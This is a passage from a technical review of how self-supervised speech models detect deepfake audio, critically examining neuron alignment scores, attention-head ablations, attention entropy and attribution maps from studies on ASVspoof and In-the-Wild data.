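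The explanation is plausible, but the error rates don't show that the varied training improved detection. XLS-R trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 15.75% on the 2019 test set and did far worse than the 2019-trained version on both 2021 sets. The 2019-trained version may have done better because the shortcuts it learned also work on closely related data. Testing both on an unrelated source such as In-the-Wild would show whether the detector with fewer shortcuts does better where those shortcuts don't help, but the table includes no such test.

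The two speech models also changed differently when trained on the same data. After fine-tuning on ASVspoof 5, the score for one of the spectral factors on the ASVspoof 2019 development set rose by 11.8 points in HuBERT and by 2.7 in XLS-R. Gender scores rose on most datasets. In XLS-R, they mostly rose more after training on ASVspoof 2019 (31% male voices) than after training on ASVspoof 5 (47%). In HuBERT it was the reverse, so the developers rule out the overall gender imbalance as the main cause. But the overall ratio is probably the wrong thing to check, because gender helps a detector only if the ratio differs between real and fake recordings.

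### Large-scale post-training, and the silence that remains

The developers also examined a version of XLS-R after post-training, which is supervised training on a large mixture of real and artificial speech. For this, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, added an average over time and a single linear layer on top of a speech model, then updated the whole network on 56,000 hours of real speech and 18,000 hours of speech with artifacts, in over a hundred languages. The two-billion-parameter XLS-R then had an EER of 1.23% on In-the-Wild, which they had kept out of training. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, collected from social media, none of their models got an EER below 25% without further training.

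Post-training brought the gender score back to almost zero and the scores for the two spectral factors to within 1.6 points of their level in the frozen model. In most cases it also lowered the scores for differences among fakes below their frozen level. On ASVspoof 2019, for example, the attack score fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. The exception was silence, whose score was still 8.1 points above its frozen level on ASVspoof 2019 and 5.3 points above it on the deepfake set of ASVspoof 2021.

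The composition of the training data may explain both the improvement and its limits. Almost half of the 18,000 hours are vocoded copies of real recordings, which should keep the original pauses, so pause length does not help distinguish them from the originals. But the data also seem to include all of ASVspoof 2019, where pause length helps a great deal. Ge and colleagues list 11.85 hours of real speech from that dataset. This is a plausible 3.4 seconds per recording if they used all 12,483 real recordings, but an implausible 16.5 seconds if they used only the training set. They set aside the validation files for choosing the best model and trained on the rest, so the network had probably seen the test recordings with their labels. The silence score on ASVspoof 2019 may therefore partly reflect what the network learned about those recordings. Measuring it on a dataset with a similar silence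 gap that was not in the training data would be more informative.

The models may also differ in size. Ge and colleagues post-trained only the one- and two-billion-parameter versions of XLS-R. If the frozen and fine-tuned XLS-R was the common 0.3-billion version, the comparison with the post-trained model mixes the effects of training and size.

### Does a lower score go with fewer errors?

If alignment with differences among fakes is harmful, the model with less of it should make fewer errors. To test this, the developers compared the fine-tuned XLS-R and HuBERT for each combination of training set, test set and factor within the fakes (vocoder or attack). The model with the lower alignment score also had the lower EER in 18 of 22 comparisons. In three of the four exceptions, the alignment scores differed by less than two points.

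The 18 of 22 result is weaker support than it looks. XLS-R had the lower EER in all eight pairings of training and test set, so the count shows only that XLS-R also had the lower alignment score in 18 cases. Any other property on which XLS-R usually scores lower than HuBERT would have passed the same check. The result is closer to one comparison between two models than to 22 independent ones.

The fourth exception is XLS-R on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set. After training on ASVspoof 2019, it had a higher attack score than HuBERT, by 6.8 points, but a lower EER (3.81% against 5.91%). More than 80% of the fakes in that set are voice conversion, on which XLS-R had an EER of about 5%. Its EER on text-to-speech was about 10%, and HuBERT did better there. The vectors for text-to-speech and real speech were also more similar in XLS-R (cosine 0.45) than in HuBERT (0.24). The neuron patterns therefore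 pointed to a weakness on text-to-speech that didn't show in the overall EER.

A better test would compare attacks within one model, so that the difference between XLS-R and HuBERT could not affect the result. For each attack, one could measure how close its vector lies to the vector for real speech and check whether the closest attacks are the hardest to detect. The sixteen test attacks in ASVspoof 5 would give sixteen points per model.

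### Correlated factors, pooled layers and untouched neurons

The shares of different factors can overlap. In the three-neuron example, a factor that affects neurons 1 and 2 equally has the direction (1, 1, 0) and explains 50% of Δ. Adding the 44% for silence and the 56% for codecs gives 150%. Overlap is almost certain in ASVspoof 2019, where pause length depends on the type of attack, so the scores for attack type and silence each include some of the other factor's effect. The developers acknowledge that a share they attribute to one group may come from a correlated one, and they suggest adding more groups. Removing the silence direction from both Δ and the attack subspace before projecting would be more direct and would show how much of the attack score is left.

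The scores also can't be compared with the layer rankings of the earlier studies, because the vectors cover all layers at once. A shift in a layer that the detector hardly uses counts as much as an equal shift in a layer that determines its decision. Calculating the scores layer by layer would be a small change and could show, for instance, whether the silence that persists after post-training is limited to the lowest layers or present throughout the network.

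The more serious gap is that the method never changes a neuron's activity. Like the directions that worked best in Lee's experiments, Δ is a difference of averages, but it is computed from counts of active neurons, while the back end receives the model's output vectors. A silence score of 14% means that the real-fake difference and the silence difference share some neurons, not that 14% of the detector's decision depends on silence.

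Erasing neurons would test this. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) used this method in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, which studied a general audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They found 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech. Setting these to zero lowered the accuracy for those two emotions, while setting 22 random neurons to zero had smaller effects, scattered over all the emotions. Researchers could similarly erase the neurons that respond to silence in a fine-tuned spoofing detector, erase equally many random ones for comparison, and measure the EER on original and trimmed recordings.

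### Sparse features instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which limits any analysis that treats neurons as units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to address this problem. It converts a layer's vector into a much longer one with only a few non-zero entries, then reconstructs the original from it. Ideally, each entry represents one recognisable property.

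Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They found features for laughter, whispering and environmental noise, and over half of the features reappeared when they repeated the training with a different random seed. A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), changed selected features and so cut the share of non-speech clips that the small version of Whisper treated as speech from 72.6% to 14.1%. Neither study concerns spoofing, and no published work seems to use a sparse autoencoder to find out how a speech model represents fake voices.

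The closest work to measuring this for individual neurons is *Sparse Deepfake Detection Promotes Better Disentanglement* (Teissier, Tahon and colleagues, 2025). They modified AASIST, a detector with no pretrained speech model, so that it keeps only the *k* largest values in its last hidden layer and sets the rest to zero. They trained versions with 160 and 320 values in that layer on ASVspoof 5. The best version, which keeps 20 of 320 values, had an EER of 23.36% on the test set, compared with 28.94% for the original AASIST.

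Sparsity did not help consistently. With 320 numbers, keeping only 100 of them raised the EER from 25.88% to 31.96%. The original AASIST had the lowest error on the development set, so choosing by development error would not have selected the winning version. The winning version also has the same development results as the one with 320 numbers and no sparsity, down to the fourth decimal of the second error measure, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

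Teissier and colleagues also measured how far each attack's information is concentrated in single numbers, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all) to 1 (all in one). With 320 numbers, sparsity raised the score for most attacks in the development set from between 0.05 and 0.11 to about 0.2. That is still the score an attack would have if its information were spread evenly over about 100 of the 320 numbers. They left out the attacks that the detector failed to recognise, including the snippet-joining A12.

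One neuron, picked as an extreme case, responded only to attack A13. Another responded to every attack but not to real speech, which is closer to how a general feature for synthetic speech would behave. The published plot uses the development set, so it doesn't show whether this neuron would also respond to the unfamiliar attacks in the test set.

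## Which attention heads carry the evidence

Attention heads combine information from different moments of a recording, whereas neurons process each frame separately. Mallat and colleagues removed heads one at a time from frozen WavLM Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base and measured how the error on ASVspoof 5 changed. Detection depended mostly on a few heads, and three or four of the twelve in each tested layer made it worse.

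They tested layer 7 of WavLM Base and layer 5 of wav2vec 2.0 Base, where their linear probes had the lowest development error. (Other studies prefer other layers of WavLM Base.)

### Removing one head

Each head in these models outputs 64 numbers per frame. The layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads into 768 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection *W<sub>O</sub>*. If *z<sub>h,i</sub>* is the output of head *h* at frame *i*, and *W<sub>O</sub><sup>(h)</sup>* is the block of 64 columns that multiplies it, the result is a sum with one term per head:

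$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{h=0}^{11} W_O^{(h)}\, z_{h,i}$$

Mallat and colleagues set one head's 64 columns to zero. Its term disappears, and the other eleven stay as they were.

A head's output has to be set to zero before the projection mixes the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes the easy mistake of overwriting 64 of the 768 numbers that come out of the projection, each of which already mixes all the heads. In GPT-2 small, a language model, the head effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

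Setting a head to zero can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a milder alternative: replacing the head's output with its average over the dataset. The choice probably matters little here, because the two outputs differ by a constant, and adding a constant to every recording's score doesn't change the EER. Only the nonlinear steps between the head and the probe could make the rankings differ.

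A bigger limitation is that layer 7 adds its output to the vectors it receives, so evidence from layers 1 to 6 reaches the probe even if a head in layer 7 is removed. Mallat and colleagues kept between one and twelve heads but never removed all twelve, so it is unclear how much the twelve contribute together. The 72 heads in layers 1 to 6 are untested.

### Helpful, interfering and redundant heads

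A head counted as a detector if removing it raised the equal error rate (EER), as interfering if removing it lowered the EER, and as redundant if removing it barely changed the EER. In WavLM, removing head 8, 0 or 6 raised the EER by 1.5, 1.4 or 1.2 percentage points, respectively, while removing most other heads had a negligible effect.

They then ranked the heads and kept only the best ones, without retraining the probe.

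| | WavLM Base, layer 7 | wav2vec 2.0 Base, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EER with all 12 heads | 5.66% | 6.85% |
| Heads kept | 9 | 8 |
| EER with those heads | 4.92% | 5.31% |
| Relative reduction | 13% | 22% |

The gains came mostly from A11, A12 and A13, the development attacks that the full layer detected worst.

Mallat and colleagues used one random sample to rank the heads and choose how many to keep, then measured the EER on two others that shared no recordings with the first, to avoid exaggerating the gain. But all three samples contain the same eight attacks, so the choice of heads is fitted to those attacks. The method requires labelled fakes but no retraining.

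The samples are also small. The paper reports 2,000 real recordings and 2,000 per attack, which would make 18,000, but it gives the total as 5,200. That total fits 2,000 real recordings and 400 per attack. If the three samples are equally large, each has about 670 real recordings, and WavLM's improvement of 0.74 points corresponds to about five of them. The full layer's EER was 5.4% in the probing experiment and 5.66% here, a difference about a third as large as the improvement.

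Huang recommends comparing the chosen heads with randomly chosen ones, which Mallat and colleagues did not do. The comparison would take little compute, since there are only 220 ways to remove three heads out of twelve and 495 ways to remove four. The team had already tried 8,191 combinations of layers.

### Why removing a head can help

The probe was trained on attacks A01 to A08, on which its EER is close to zero whichever head is missing. Training therefore did not penalize reliance on a head whose output separates those eight attacks from real speech but causes errors on others. If this explanation is right, a head is "interfering" only relative to a particular probe and set of attacks, and a probe trained on other attacks might make good use of the same head. Retraining the probe on the nine remaining heads would help to test this.

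The EER near zero also hides smaller effects. Huang makes the same point about accuracy, which can't fall further once a model gets everything wrong and may not change when a model that gets nearly everything right becomes less confident. A head that appears to have no effect on the training attacks could still widen the gap between the scores of real and fake speech.

Other studies have found gains from removing parts of speech models. Yang, Liu and Lee (*Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, 2020) improved the classification of speech sounds by removing heads with widely spread attention from Mockingjay, an earlier speech model. For spoofing detection, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (*Hybrid Pruning*, 2025) fine-tuned WavLM Base while the network learned which heads, neurons and convolutional filters to switch off. Removing 10% of the parameters lowered the EER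 on the ASVspoof 5 test set from 4.56% to 3.75%, but removing 50% raised it to 8.74%. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting, which fits the explanation above. Their half-size model kept more of its attention in the lower layers, which Mallat and colleagues did not examine.

A head's role can also depend on which other heads are present. If two heads supply the same evidence, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary unless they are removed together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found strong dependence of this kind in language models. They learned scaling factors for the outputs of all heads at once and repeated this with ten random seeds. Across their tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but few did so in every run. Mallat and colleagues acknowledge that removing single heads may understate redundancy,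 which their experiment with groups of heads partly addresses.

### The check on later attacks

To check whether the heads' roles hold beyond the development attacks, Mallat and colleagues repeated the removal of each head on the test set attacks, A17 to A32. Averaged over attacks, the effect of removing WavLM's heads 0 and 8 grew from about 1.0–1.4 to 2.1–2.6 points. The interfering heads still hurt detection, and removing one from wav2vec 2.0 lowered the EER by 2 to 3 points.

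This is the best evidence that the roles are not an accident of the development set, although seven of the sixteen test attacks build on a system from that set. Mallat and colleagues also conclude that the roles become more pronounced as attacks move further from the training data. But the effects may be larger simply because the scores of real and fake recordings overlap more on those attacks, so the same change in scores moves more recordings across the threshold. Mallat and colleagues report no test-set EER for the nine-head and eight-head versions, so the size of the practical gain on new attacks is unknown.

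### What a head encodes and what it contributes

A classifier using any single attention head from WavLM's layer 7 can identify which attack produced a fake recording 76% to 82% of the time, far above chance. Mallat and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate real from fake speech, again using one head's output averaged over the recording.

| Heads of layer 7 | Attack named correctly | EER of the head alone | Effect of removal |
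|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8 | 79–81% | 11.3–11.7% | Raises the EER by 1.4 and 1.5 points |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 78–82% | 11.4–17.9% | Helps on some attacks, hurts on others |
| 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 76–79% | 13.1–26.2% | Head 6 raises the EER by 1.2 points |

No single head comes close to the full layer's 5.4%. How well a head identifies the attack does not predict whether it helps the detector. Head 5 hurts detection on most attacks but helps with A11. Removing head 6 has the third-largest effect, although it is among the weakest heads on its own.

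Every head encodes the attack, which is unsurprising because all twelve compute their output from the same frame vectors, so any information that identifies the attack in layer 6 is available to each of them. Heads with random matrices might do nearly as well, but nobody has tried them. The attack classifier was also trained on other recordings from the same eight attacks, so it could use any artifact specific to one system. Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024), in *ASASVIcomtech*, found that A13 and A14 score much lower than the other development attacks on an automatic measure of speech quality, which would make them easier to identify.

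A head's contribution depends on its output, how much weight the probe gives that output, and whether other heads already provide the same evidence.

### Attention entropy

Mallat and colleagues also looked for a difference between real and fake speech that does not involve a probe. For every frame, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over all frames of the recording. Entropy measures how widely it spreads that weight. For frame *i* it is

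$$H_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\log_2\frac{1}{a_{ij}}$$

where *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight that frame *i* gives to frame *j*. The attention entropy of a head is the mean of *H<sub>i</sub>* over the whole recording. In a recording of only four frames, one frame's weights could look like this:

| Weights on the four frames | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally weighted frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits | 4 |
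| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 bits | 2.6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 1 |

A four-second clip has 199 frames, so its entropy can be at most log<sub>2</sub> 199, or 7.64 bits.

Attention had lower entropy on fake speech than on real speech, meaning it was more focused. The difference was statistically significant for 130 of WavLM's 144 heads and 132 of wav2vec 2.0's after correction for multiple comparisons, but it was small, at most 0.15 bits in WavLM and 0.20 in wav2vec 2.0. A drop of 0.15 bits is equivalent to a head spreading its attention evenly over 10% fewer frames.

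The gap was largest at layer 7 in WavLM and layer 5 in wav2vec 2.0, the same layers where the probes did best, and it peaked there on the training attacks too. Over the twelve layers, the rank correlation between the gap and the probe's EER was −0.87 in WavLM and −0.76 in wav2vec 2.0. Mallat and colleagues suggest using the gap to find a good layer without training a probe. However, their earlier WavLM probes, which added the standard deviation to the pooling and also used ASVspoof 5, did best at layer 11 rather than layer 7.

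They then trained a logistic regression on nothing but the 144 entropies of each recording.

| | WavLM Base | wav2vec 2.0 Base |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the best layer | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Entropies, trained on A01–A08, tested on A09–A16 | 5.95% | 9.69% |
| Entropies, trained on seven development attacks, tested on the eighth (average) | 2.98% | 3.49% |

For WavLM, 144 attention entropies, which contain nothing about the content of the frames, do almost as well as the probe. The comparison slightly favors the entropies because they come from all twelve layers, while the probe uses only one. The errors near 3% come from an easier test, in which the attacks belong to the same generation of systems and the real speech in training also comes from the development set.

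Mallat and colleagues suggest that attention concentrates on a few frames where synthesis leaves artifacts, which natural speech lacks. They did not check where the attention goes, and a gap equivalent to 10% fewer frames could also come from a slight narrowing of attention everywhere.

### Whether silence, length or compression explains the gap

Mallat and colleagues tested the alternative explanation that attention simply follows the loudest frames. The attention of the best detector heads was almost uncorrelated with frame energy (at most 0.1 in either direction), so loudness is unlikely to explain those heads. However, the classifier uses all 144 heads, and this correlation does not measure how many frames a head spreads its attention over.

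Silence can change a head's attention entropy. In Mockingjay, Yang and colleagues found heads that attend to silence and others that avoid it. A head that spreads its attention evenly over speech and ignores pauses would have an entropy of 7.64 bits on a four-second clip without pauses, and 7.48 bits if a tenth of the frames were silent. That difference is as large as the biggest gap in WavLM. Longer pauses in fakes would lower the entropy of such heads, and longer pauses in real speech would raise the entropy of heads that attend to silence.

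Silence at the start of the recordings probably doesn't cause the entropy gap. Martín-Doñas and colleagues found that in the training set, only real clips and fakes from A07 and A08 start with a delay. They also found that delays in the development set, where Mallat and colleagues also measured the gap, were negligible and unrelated to whether a clip was real or fake. Pauses between words could still be the cause, because neither team compared them.

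Length matters less because Mallat and colleagues cut all recordings to four seconds, but some clips are shorter than that. Development clips mostly run from 3 to 10 seconds, and A11 includes clips of under 3 seconds. Without padding, a three-second clip has 149 frames and a maximum entropy of 7.22 bits, 0.42 below that of a four-second clip. If Mallat and colleagues padded short clips, the added zeros would change the features, as Elabid and Arar showed for WavLM Base. Short real clips would be affected too, so length could explain some of the detection of A11 but is unlikely to explain a gap across all eight attacks.

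Codecs are easier to rule out as the source of the gap, because Wang and colleagues added compression only to the test set and the entropies come from the training and development sets. For the same reason, nobody knows whether the gap survives compression, although the head roles did carry over to the compressed test recordings. MP3 compression could still have left a trace that differs between the classes, because LibriVox distributes its audiobooks as MP3 files and a vocoder's output has not been through that step.

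Another untested possibility is that some of the real speech was in the models' pretraining data. Both models were pretrained on LibriSpeech, and Wang and colleagues removed its speakers only from the test set, so the real recordings used to measure the entropy gap may include speakers, or even passages, from pretraining.

Comparing each real recording with a vocoded copy of itself would settle much of this. The copy has the same words, pauses and length, so any remaining gap in entropy would have to come from the vocoder or from the model's familiarity with the original. Using recordings by speakers outside LibriSpeech would rule out familiarity.

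## Which moments of a recording drive the score

A forensic analyst who has to defend a detector's verdict needs to know which part of the recording caused it, such as a pause, an "s" or the end of a word. Attribution methods divide the detector's score among the moments of the recording. Checking that the resulting map describes what the detector does takes much more work than producing it, and the published checks partly contradict the maps.

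### Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when one input number changes slightly. It fails where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though it alone determines the output.

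Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input *x′*, the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*, collecting the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the network's score, *i* numbers the inputs, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The shares of all inputs add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). In practice, a program sums the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, and the user can check the total of the shares against this difference.

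Suppose a detector's fake score is the smaller of two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> for unusually clean pauses and *x*<sub>2</sub> for smeared consonants, so a recording scores high only if it has both. A recording with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3 scores 1.

| Method and baseline | Share of the pauses | Share of the consonants |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
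| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |

On the line from (0, 0), *x*<sub>1</sub> is always the smaller number, so it alone determines the score and gets all the credit. On the line from (1, 0), *x*<sub>1</sub> never changes, so it gets no credit. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when the inputs are changed one at a time, in every possible order. Here, whichever input changes last raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit. All three rows are valid ways to divide the same total.

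The baseline is supposed to represent the absence of evidence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates with images that a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, even when they make up the object, because they don't differ from the baseline. A baseline of zeros, the default in many programs, can also lie far from anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the line from the baseline to the input then starts where training never constrained the gradients.

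### Three detectors and 100 recordings

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to three detectors built on WavLM Base+. Their back ends are AASIST, CA-MHFA (an attention-based pooling method from speaker verification) and SLS (Sensitive Layer Selection). The team trained the detectors on ASVspoof 5 and fine-tuned WavLM along with each back end, so the results reflect what the models learned from labelled data. The test-set EERs were 4.06% for AASIST, 5.26% for CA-MHFA and 3.98% for SLS.

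They attributed the score to WavLM's frame vectors rather than to the waveform. Each frame has 768 numbers in each of 13 layer outputs, so it receives 9,984 shares, which they added up:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=1}^{13}\sum_{d=1}^{768} \mathrm{IG}_{l,t,d}$$

A positive *A<sub>t</sub>* means that frame *t* pushes the score towards fake, and a negative one that it pushes towards real.

This sum over layers hides which layer mattered. If layer 3 contributes +5 at some frame and layer 10 contributes −5, they cancel in the map. Summing the same shares over frames instead would give each layer's contribution to the decision with almost no extra computation, and Staněk and colleagues could have compared the result with the layer rankings from single-layer probes. The map is also less precise in time than it looks. By the upper layers, attention has mixed information from the rest of the recording into every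 frame vector, so a high share for a silent frame may come from the word next to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a neutral score. Staněk and colleagues instead used the average frame vector of the real training speech, repeated at every frame, and argue that the shares then isolate the traces of spoofing. That seems too strong, because a real voice on an unusual microphone also differs from the average. The baseline also doesn't correspond to any real speech, since it averages vowels, consonants and pauses into one frame and repeats that frame throughout. The shares add up to the difference between the recording's score and the baseline's, but the team does not report the baseline's score.

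For the analysis they picked 100 test recordings:

- 60 that all three detectors classified correctly with high confidence (32 fakes, two per attack, and 28 real recordings)
- 20 that all three got confidently wrong, half of them fake
- 20 close to the detectors' thresholds

Three researchers who work on deepfake speech listened on headphones while viewing the map and the spectrogram. For each detector, they marked the segment with the highest attribution and gave it a label, such as silence, breath, phoneme, codec noise or "unclear". They also rated how concentrated the attribution was, from 1 (spread out) to 5.

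| Detector | Cues in the highest-attribution segments | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Pauses and background noise, especially unusually clean silence and abrupt changes in the noise | 1–2 |
| CA-MHFA | Single speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants, and abrupt word beginnings and endings | 4–5 |
| SLS | Unnatural cuts, word endings without natural reverberation, missing frequency bands | 1 |

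Natural breathing was one of the few cues on which the detectors often agreed, and it counted towards real. Distorted breaths counted towards fake.

The evidence for the table is limited. Staněk and colleagues do not report how often each label occurred for each detector or how well the annotators agreed. They also do not say whether the annotators knew which detector a map came from or whether the recording was fake. Their own illustration, a fake recording, fits the summary poorly because the highest attribution fell on an "s" for AASIST, on an "e" for CA-MHFA, and on a word ending and silence for SLS. Some cues may also have no name, since *Visual and Aural Explanations for Transformer-Based Deepfake Detection* reports that the most accurate detectors often attend to features without an obvious meaning.

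Staněk and colleagues conclude that the three detectors complement each other, but combining their scores gave an EER of 3.77%, only 0.21 points below SLS alone. They attribute the small gain to weaknesses that the detectors share.

The detectors' main shared weakness was heavily compressed audio, which accounted for most of the confident errors. All three gave high fake scores to real recordings that had passed through codecs such as Opus or the telephone codec AMR, and the attribution for these recordings was spread over their whole length. The ASVspoof 5 training data contain no such compression, and the distortions the team added during training imitated only one simple telephone encoding. A28, the pretrained YourTTS system that was also hard for late-layer probes on WavLM Base, dominated the confident errors too.

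### Masking silence and loud frames

To test the labels, Staněk and colleagues altered the cues in the whole test set and measured the errors again. For silence, they replaced the vector of every non-speech frame with a mix of 10% of the original and 90% of the average vector of real silence. For loud speech sounds, they replaced each frame above 75% of a recording's energy range with the mean of its nearest unmasked neighbours. The EER below uses a new threshold for each condition, and the last two columns use the threshold from the unaltered test set.

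| Detector | Change | EER | Fakes accepted, old threshold | Real rejected, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | None | 4.06% | 4.06% | 4.06% |
| AASIST | Silence | 5.08% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| AASIST | Loud frames | 17.81% | 22.41% | 8.73% |
| CA-MHFA | None | 5.26% | 5.26% | 5.26% |
| CA-MHFA | Silence | 5.32% | 5.50% | 5.19% |
| CA-MHFA | Loud frames | 5.17% | 5.12% | 5.20% |
| SLS | None | 3.98% | 3.98% | 3.98% |
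| SLS | Silence | 4.54% | 47.01% | 0.90% |
| SLS | Loud frames | 4.03% | 5.64% | 3.20% |

At the old threshold, silence masking has a catastrophic effect on AASIST, since practically every fake passes. Staněk and colleagues describe it that way and take it as direct support for their label, but practically every real recording passes as well, and with a new threshold the EER is only about one point higher than before. Masking moved all the scores towards real, because it put the average of real silence into every recording, and left their order nearly intact. AASIST's score is therefore very sensitive to what the silent frames contain, but that doesn't show that those frames are needed to tell fakes from real speech.

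The small rise in EER doesn't show that the detector hardly needs silence either. If a detector used only silence and scored it linearly, the mix would shrink the differences between recordings to a tenth and add roughly the same constant to every score. The order of the scores, and so the EER, would hardly change. Replacing the silent frames completely would distinguish a detector that uses only silence from one that hardly needs it. A control that moves the same number of speech frames towards their real average would show whether the shift is specific to silence.

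The result for loud frames is harder to reconcile with the labels. Smoothing them raised the error rate of AASIST, supposedly the detector of background and pauses, from 4.06% to 17.81%, while CA-MHFA, supposedly the detector of speech sounds, did not get worse. The share of fakes that AASIST accepted rose from 4.06% to 22.41%. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST flags the smoothing as an unnatural edit, but that would push scores towards fake and let fewer fakes pass. A simpler explanation is that AASIST had been detecting many fakes from their loud speech frames and lost that evidence.

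For CA-MHFA, the paper suggests that the detector turned to other consonants and to word boundaries. This is plausible because the masking mostly spared the cues the paper had assigned to this detector. The loudest frames are mainly vowels, and an "s" or the burst of a "t" is usually quieter. The experiment therefore does not test whether CA-MHFA relies on those cues. The aligner that located the frames also identifies each sound, so masking the consonants specifically would have been a small change.

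Two more alterations affected all three detectors. Weakening the band from 1,000 to 1,600 Hz raised the EERs by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. AASIST's new EER of 4.53% must be wrong, because the EER has to lie between its two error rates at the old threshold, which were 3.97% and 4.48%. Reducing the loudness of peaks and then amplifying the whole recording raised the EERs to between 6.78% and 7.67%. At the old threshold, the detectors rejected 8.38% to 11.93% of real voices, while the share of fakes they accepted stayed about the same. This supports the claim that these detectors treat flattened energy as a sign of a fake. Staněk and colleagues take it as confirmation of a broader claim, that the detectors confuse compression with synthesis. But this alteration compresses the range of loudness, whereas a codec such as Opus discards detail to save data. Comparing errors on the coded and uncoded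 recordings in the test set would test the broader claim.

### Four methods on one detector

None of these alterations targets the moments that the map itself ranks highest. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, did that for the fine-tuned combination of wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST that Lee also examined. They compared four attribution methods. One was their own, Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy (GATR), which follows information back through the attention layers. It keeps a table *R* with one row and one column per frame, which records how much each original frame has contributed to each current one. At first every frame contains only itself, so *R* starts as the identity matrix. Each layer then updates it:

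$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R, \qquad \bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A_h \odot A_h)^+\right]$$

*A<sub>h</sub>* holds the attention weights of head *h*, and ∇*A<sub>h</sub>* is the gradient of the score with respect to them. The method multiplies the two entry by entry, drops negative products and averages over the heads. Attention weights alone can be misleading, as Won's experiment showed, and multiplying by the gradient reduces the influence of weights that hardly affect the score. A weighted average over the rows of *R* gives one value per frame. Unlike the sum over WavLM's frame vectors, GATR accounts for the mixing of frames in the transformer, although it ignores the feed-forward blocks.

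The other three methods were Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients, and two approximations of Shapley values, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. On ASVspoof 2019, DeepSHAP gave more importance to non-speech and GradientSHAP to speech. Much of this difference may come from their baselines, which were 20 real recordings for DeepSHAP and a waveform of zeros (digital silence) for GradientSHAP. A silent stretch hardly differs from digital silence, so GradientSHAP can assign it little importance, however much the detector relies on it.

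To decide which method to trust, Grinberg and colleagues replaced 10% to 90% of each recording with noise and measured the area under the resulting EER curve. If a method is reliable, noise should raise the error a lot when it covers the moments the method ranks highest, and only a little when it covers those it ranks lowest.

| Method | ASVspoof 2019, highest-ranked | ASVspoof 2019, lowest-ranked | In-the-Wild, highest-ranked | In-the-Wild, lowest-ranked |
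|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 32.78 | 26.48 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 42.41 | 18.16 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 39.80 | 23.28 |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 25.75 | 12.74 |

GATR was by far the best of the four methods at finding moments the detector doesn't need. It was not good at finding the moments the detector does need, and on In-the-Wild it was the worst at this. On recordings in which only some stretches are synthetic, 51% of GATR's top-ranked moments fell in those stretches, compared with 40% to 44% for the other methods. A random map would score the share of the audio that is synthetic, which Grinberg and colleagues don't report. They chose GATR by majority vote over all their measures, some of which multiply the waveform by the map and check that the detector's verdict stays the same. A completely flat map would get a perfect score on those measures.

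They then used GATR to test common beliefs about what detectors use. In real recordings, non-speech had the highest relevance in both datasets. This detector was trained on ASVspoof 2019, so the result may reflect the silence shortcut. For fakes, the quietest speech, where words begin and end, mattered most in ASVspoof 2019 and non-speech least, but on In-the-Wild the loudest speech mattered most and the quietest least. Consonants ranked second among speech sounds in ASVspoof 2019, behind unstressed vowels, and last on In-the-Wild. A list of cues drawn from 100 recordings of one dataset, like the one for the three WavLM detectors, could change just as much on another dataset.

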